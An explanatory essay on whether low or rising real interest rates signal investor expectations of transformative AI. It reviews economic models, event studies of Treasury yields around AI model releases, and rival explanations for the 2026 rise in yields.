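The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person who gets richer when AI arrives. A 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca drops this assumption, and in it AI lowers interest rates. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

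Andrews and Farboodi discuss this mechanism, in which the households that set the price of safe bonds lose out from AI. These households expect to be poorer, so they save more. If they see a 20% chance that AI will cut their consumption by a fifth, and γ is 2, the price of a safe bond rises by about 11%, which lowers a 10-year yield by about 1.1 percentage points.

A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached the opposite conclusion. In that model, automation transfers workers' income to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to accumulate capital beforehand. They accept a low productive return on capital because it also gives them a claim on future AI labour, and the interest rate rises above that return. One-year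 rates reach 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

In both models AI takes income from workers, but their predicted interest rates differ by ten percentage points or more. Whether the prospect of AI raises or lowers rates depends on who holds which assets and what wealth will buy after AI arrives, and no historical episode provides data for estimating either.

Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, proposes another way AI could lower rates, which Andrews and Farboodi also describe. An AI boom produces capital gains that go mostly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. The additional saving pushes rates down, and low rates support high share prices and more investment in AI. This account doesn't require anyone to expect to become poorer, so falling yields are compatible with optimism about consumption in general.

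Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in their January 2023 post. They conceded that unequal gains would dampen the rise in rates but gave two reasons not to overstate this effect. First, prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so if a small elite expected to become extremely rich, its reluctance to save would have the most influence on rates. Second, growth of 30% could not happen without benefits across the whole economy.

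The first reply works only if the future winners can borrow heavily against their expected wealth. Their November paper describes models with limits on borrowing, in which the person who most wants to save sets the interest rate. In an AI transition, that person might be a well-paid professional who expects to lose their job. The second reply is stronger for growth of 30% than for the 11% in Maresca's model. It also assumes that people receive the benefits as income they can count on. A worker who expects to depend on a government programme that does not exist yet may well save more in the meantime.

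### Saving before extinction

Some readers of the post doubted that fear of extinction would stop people from saving. Debts and savings matter only if humanity survives, so even a pessimist should plan for survival.

The theory already allows for this. Someone with γ = 1 who has a fixed sum to spend over two years, with no interest and no impatience, spends half in each year if they are sure to survive. If their chance of surviving to the second year is 50%, they spend two thirds in the first year and keep a third. They still plan for survival, but the argument requires only that they save less.

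The evidence on whether people behave this way is indirect. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy and people then saved more and spent more on education. They also cite a finding that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In both cases, people were responding to their own risk of death rather than a risk to everyone, and they had a diagnosis or a visible change in survival rates to act on. Someone who has read that AI might end the world has much weaker grounds for certainty. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how extinction risk affects interest rates.

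Fear of a catastrophe that people would survive would have the opposite effect, since they would save to prepare for it. If investors feared both kinds of disaster, rates might therefore stay roughly where they were.

### Whether informed traders would correct the price

The argument so far concerns what investors expect. The conclusion that transformative AI is actually far off also requires the third premise, that investors would have noticed if it were close. The usual defence of this premise is that anyone who knows better than the market can make money by trading, and their trades move the price.

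A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this incentive fails for AI. A trader who bets correctly on short timelines collects the winnings either just before extinction or in a world so rich that the money hardly matters. People who foresee transformative AI therefore have little reason to bet on it, so prices can stay wrong.

Chow and colleagues suggest two trades to anyone who thinks markets are wrong. One is to borrow at today's low rates and spend the money now, on oneself or on causes such as AI safety research. This avoids the objection, because the borrower benefits first, and repayment falls due in a world where it is impossible or painless. But few people can borrow for 30 years at close to the government's rate, and most loans require regular payments.

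The other trade is to bet that real rates will rise. This bet can make money if other investors start to expect AI, even if AI never arrives. Suppose a trader shorts a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at maturity, by borrowing the bond and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. If investors come to believe three years later that AI has a 50% chance of making the payment worthless, the bond's price halves. The trader keeps most of the difference and still has time to spend it.

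A trader can thus profit from being early, but only if other investors change their minds well before AI arrives. If AI came suddenly, or investors dismissed the signs until the last few months, the profit would come too late to be of much use. The trader also needs enough money to hold the position until then. If the real rate instead fell by one point over those three years, the bond's price would rise by about 30% on top of the interest, and whoever lent the bond would demand more collateral. The trade is therefore unattractive to someone who expects AI in fifteen years, but less so to someone who expects the evidence to become obvious within two years.

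The objection therefore weakens the third premise but not the second. If most investors expected transformative AI soon, they would save less, and rates would rise without anyone placing a bet. Bets matter when a well-informed minority disagrees with everyone else. Halperin says that people in San Francisco are already moving tens of billions of dollars on the belief that another industrial revolution is close. The US Treasury market is worth tens of trillions, so a group moving tens of billions could be right about AI and still have little effect on the 30-year yield.

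## What bond yields have done as AI has advanced

If low real interest rates are a sign of long timelines, news suggesting that transformative AI is closer should raise those rates. Andrews and Farboodi found that US government bond yields usually fell when AI companies released new models. Yet real yields are much higher in late 2026 than they were when ChatGPT appeared.

### Yields around AI releases

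In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi study how yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measure the change from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it, and again with 30 trading days on each side. The windows start before the release because some outsiders get to try a model early. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Most of the decline started 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

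Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so a fall of this size could be chance. One test of this used 5,000 sets of random dates, matched to the number of releases in each year, and counted how often they produced a movement as extreme as the real one. A stricter test keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This allows for labs timing their releases in response to each other, but the test cannot use releases after early July 2025.

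Both tests produce a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Economists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Because the paper examines many maturities, one might look significant by chance, so the p-values below include a correction for that. The table also splits the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the date of general AI moved earlier or later around the release.

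| Releases | Random dates, 15-day window | Random dates, 30-day window | Shifted yields, 15-day window | Shifted yields, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with forecasts moving earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with forecasts moving later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The falls are significant only for the 17 releases that forecasters treated as good news about the pace of AI. Even for those releases, the evidence is weaker in the longer window, which includes more unrelated news, so there is some doubt about how long the falls last.

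A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another does not prove that the groups differ. A more direct test ranks all 30 releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved, then compares the rankings. In the 15-day window, yields tended to fall more when the Metaculus date shifted further toward the present (corrected p = 0.003). In the 30-day window, the relationship is too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.441).

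Yields still fall around the good-news releases when the authors drop any one, two or three dates, so the result does not depend on a single odd episode such as the release of GPT-4, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping some combinations of dates does make the result statistically insignificant.

Oddly, yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases were just less good. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good releases and 0.5 points around the 13 "bad" ones.

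### What the falls would mean in a standard model

In the bond-pricing formula, yields fall if investors expect to be poorer, become more uncertain about their future consumption, or see a smaller chance that money will be worthless.

Comparing ordinary and inflation-linked bonds helps to test whether yields changed because investors saw a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance making money worthless. That alone would not change the ratio between the prices of two bonds that mature on the same date. But ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones at maturities of nine years and longer, though the evidence is marginal at nine years and gets stronger at longer maturities. A smaller chance of worthless money may have contributed, but something else must also have changed. The direction suggests lower expected inflation, although changes in how easily investors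 could trade inflation-linked bonds might also have moved the ratio.

To quantify the alternatives, Andrews and Farboodi use a model in which everyone shares the same consumption prospects and γ is 2. They find that inflation-linked yields for periods starting at least ten years ahead fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release. The Ramsey rule multiplies growth by γ, so this fall corresponds to 0.049 points less expected consumption growth per year. It could instead correspond to a 0.098-point fall in the annual chance of an extreme outcome. Greater uncertainty explains little, because it would have lowered yields more for periods further ahead, and they found no such pattern.

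These numbers are small for one release, but over all 30 they add up to a fall of 1.47 points in annual growth or 2.93 points in the annual probability of extinction or limitless abundance. Both totals are hard to believe. The fall in growth would remove most of an ordinary 2% growth rate. For the probability to fall that far, investors would have needed to start in late 2022 with an annual probability of at least 2.9%, or about 26% per decade, and then lower it as AI improved.

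Andrews and Farboodi themselves doubt this reading because the numbers are so large and because the model assumes people can insure against every possible outcome. In the models by Maresca and Caballero, yields can fall even though investors expect AI to speed up growth.

### Safer government debt

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose that yields fall because AI would make US government debt safer. Faster growth raises tax revenue a little more than proportionally, since rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending responds much less, because the cost of a programme such as Medicare depends mainly on how many people turn 65.

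Using projections from the Congressional Budget Office, they estimate that an extra half a percentage point of annual growth would leave federal debt at about 124% of GDP in 2055, instead of 172%. An extra tenth of a point would add $1.3 trillion to the value of debt now worth about $32 trillion. They give inconsistent figures for the resulting fall in yields, 0.7 points in one place and about one point in another. On either figure, an increase of less than 0.02 points in expected growth would account for a 0.1-point fall in yields, a much smaller change in beliefs than the standard model requires. The estimate assumes that Congress would not give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

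Andrews and Farboodi found little evidence that five-year bond yields fell around the releases because investors thought a US default had become less likely. They found no lasting change in the price of five-year credit default swaps, which pay out if the US government defaults, though the price should have fallen if investors saw less risk of default. The gap between corporate and government bond yields narrowed slightly around the good-news releases, if it moved at all, but it should have widened if only government debt had become safer.

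This evidence is not conclusive, since AI might make companies safer borrowers too. A government can also shrink its debts through inflation, which default insurance would not cover. But inflation can't explain why yields on inflation-linked bonds fell as well.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that made them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its sample has 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, from late 2022 to August 2025.

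By 15 trading days after a closed release, the 30-year Treasury yield was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below its trend, while after an open release it was 0.11 to 0.15 points above. The difference between the two is highly significant, though in some tests the rise around open releases could be due to chance. Inflation-linked yields moved in the same directions, but by less. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero.

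This is hard to explain if yields respond to AI progress itself, because open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect the two kinds of model to benefit different people, or that open models lead more companies to borrow and invest. The release dates might also have coincided with unrelated market movements. Whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later made no meaningful difference to yields in this sample, contrary to Andrews and Farboodi's main result. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which make open models, yields still fell around the good-news dates, but the evidence was weaker.

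The event studies cover so few releases that the result can depend on which ones are counted. They are decent evidence that bond investors react to AI news, but poor evidence about what those investors expect AI to do.

### The rise in real yields

Yields fell around releases, but their general level rose. The US 30-year real yield went from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to an average of 2.58% in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). In August 2026 it reached about 3%, close to an 18-year high, as Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. British and German 10-year real yields were also around their highest in more than a decade.

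The St. Louis Fed also publishes monthly averages for 10-year and 20-year inflation-linked bonds:

| 2026 | 10-year real yield | 20-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| May | 2.04% | 2.50% |
| June | 2.18% | 2.53% |
| July | 2.35% | 2.70% |
| August | 2.40% | 2.76% |
| September | 2.64% | 2.92% |

The 10-year real yield was 2.92% on 16 November in the Treasury's daily series, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). It was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

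Andrews and Farboodi's sample ends in December 2025, so their results cannot explain the 2026 rise in yields. The rise doesn't contradict their results either, because an event study measures whether yields behave differently around releases than at other times. Yields can dip around each release and still rise over the years for other reasons, and the 30-year real yield rose about a percentage point during the sample period.

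From the end of 2022 to August 2026, the 30-year real yield rose by 1.4 percentage points. AI could explain the whole rise if investors at first saw no chance of it making the bond worthless before maturity and now see a 34% chance. But this calculation assumes that nothing else changed over the period, and several other things did.

### Rival explanations for 2026

A long-term yield is the average short-term interest rate that investors expect over the bond's life plus a term premium, the extra yield they require to hold a long bond instead of a series of short ones. They usually want extra yield because a long bond loses more value than a short one if interest rates rise. Faster expected growth should mainly raise expected short-term rates, while a large supply of new bonds or doubts about government finances should mainly raise the term premium. Economists can't observe the two parts separately,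 so they estimate them with models.

Between May and September, the 10-year real yield rose by 0.60 percentage points and the 20-year yield by 0.42. Together they imply that the yield for years 10 to 20 rose by only about 0.2 points, so investors were mostly demanding more for lending over the next ten years. Higher policy rates, an investment boom or AI that arrives soon would each fit this pattern better than growing worry about government debt in the 2040s.

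**Growth from AI.** *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that Jacob Manoukian, an investment strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, thinks bond investors may be anticipating better productivity from AI investment. He did not test this interpretation. The 10-year real yield rose by about 0.9 points from its May average to early December, but the size of the rise does not show what kind of growth investors might have in mind. With γ = 1, investors who became certain of 0.9 points more growth per year would produce that rise. So would investors who went from ruling out transformative AI within ten years to giving it a chance of about 8%, if they thought it would make their bonds worthless.

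AI companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, Robertson reports, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, estimated how 14 bond issues by five large technology companies between January 2023 and October 2026 affected Treasury yields (summarised in Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds*, 2026). On days when a company announced new bonds, the 10-year Treasury yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more than on other days, and the real yield by 0.031 points more. The term premium accounted for about 0.025 points of the rise, while expected short-term rates did not change significantly.

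If all 14 effects on the real yield had been permanent, they would add up to about 0.43 points, a third of the rise in the 10-year real yield since the end of 2022. AMRO's economists cite research suggesting that such effects are short-lived, but they note that investors often see large deals coming, so some of the effect may precede the announcement. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) adds that these companies now pay a larger premium over Treasury yields than they did in 2025, which makes their bonds a less direct substitute for government debt. Borrowing probably explains part of the rise, and it can raise yields even if bond investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction.

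The US deficit is about 6% of GDP. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors will pay less than they once did for the safety of Treasury bonds. His argument is consistent with the theory that AI news lowers yields by improving the government's finances, since under that theory bad fiscal news would raise them.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, tried to separate the effect of deficits on long-term yields from that of AI using a single week. AI shares fell after the November midterm elections as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. Brooks reasons that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, those yields should have fallen too. Two-year and 10-year yields did fall that week, but the 10-year yield for a period starting ten years ahead did not, and Brooks concludes that deficits were pushing up long-term yields.

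The test has limited ability to detect a change in short AI timelines. A yield for a period that starts in ten years is almost unaffected by the chance that AI makes money worthless before then, because that chance lowers the prices of 10-year and 20-year bonds in the same proportion. A change in short timelines would appear in shorter yields, which fell, but Brooks sets that fall aside. The election may also have changed expectations about deficits, and a strong jobs report came out the same week.

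This rise does not seem to come from inflation, which is one way deficits could hurt bondholders. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in the 10-year Treasury yield between late February and September was in the real yield.

**Federal Reserve rate rises.** Robertson reports that investors were expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which tends to raise real yields. Its policy rate was 3.63% in early August, according to the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026). By early December the two-year Treasury yield was 4.86%, which suggests that investors expected substantially higher policy rates over the following two years. The 10-year yield was only 0.21 points higher than the two-year yield. Expected rate rises therefore seem to explain much of the summer's rise in yields, and are consistent with its being concentrated in the first ten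 years. AI could still be an indirect cause if the Federal Reserve were responding to demand from data-centre construction.

No single explanation accounts for all the evidence. Expected rate rises fit the timing best, company borrowing has a measured but small effect, and deficits are large enough to matter. A modest increase in the perceived chance of transformative AI would also fit the data, but isn't needed to explain it.

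### The markets of 2023 in hindsight

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested that anyone who expected AI sooner than market prices implied could bet on rising real rates. That bet has paid off so far. At the end of 2022, an inflation-linked bond making a single payment in 30 years could be bought at a real yield of 1.6%. By August 2026, when yields were near 3%, it would have lost about a quarter of its value after inflation. Someone who had sold it short would have made money whether or not AI caused the rise in yields.

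AI has advanced faster since January 2023 than most forecasters expected, and the probability on Metaculus of human-level AI before 2040 has been above 95% since autumn 2023. This is some evidence that the investors who set bond prices in 2023 were wrong. But those prices were evidence about explosive growth and extinction rather than AI's abilities, and US growth was still only 1.5% to 2% in August 2026.
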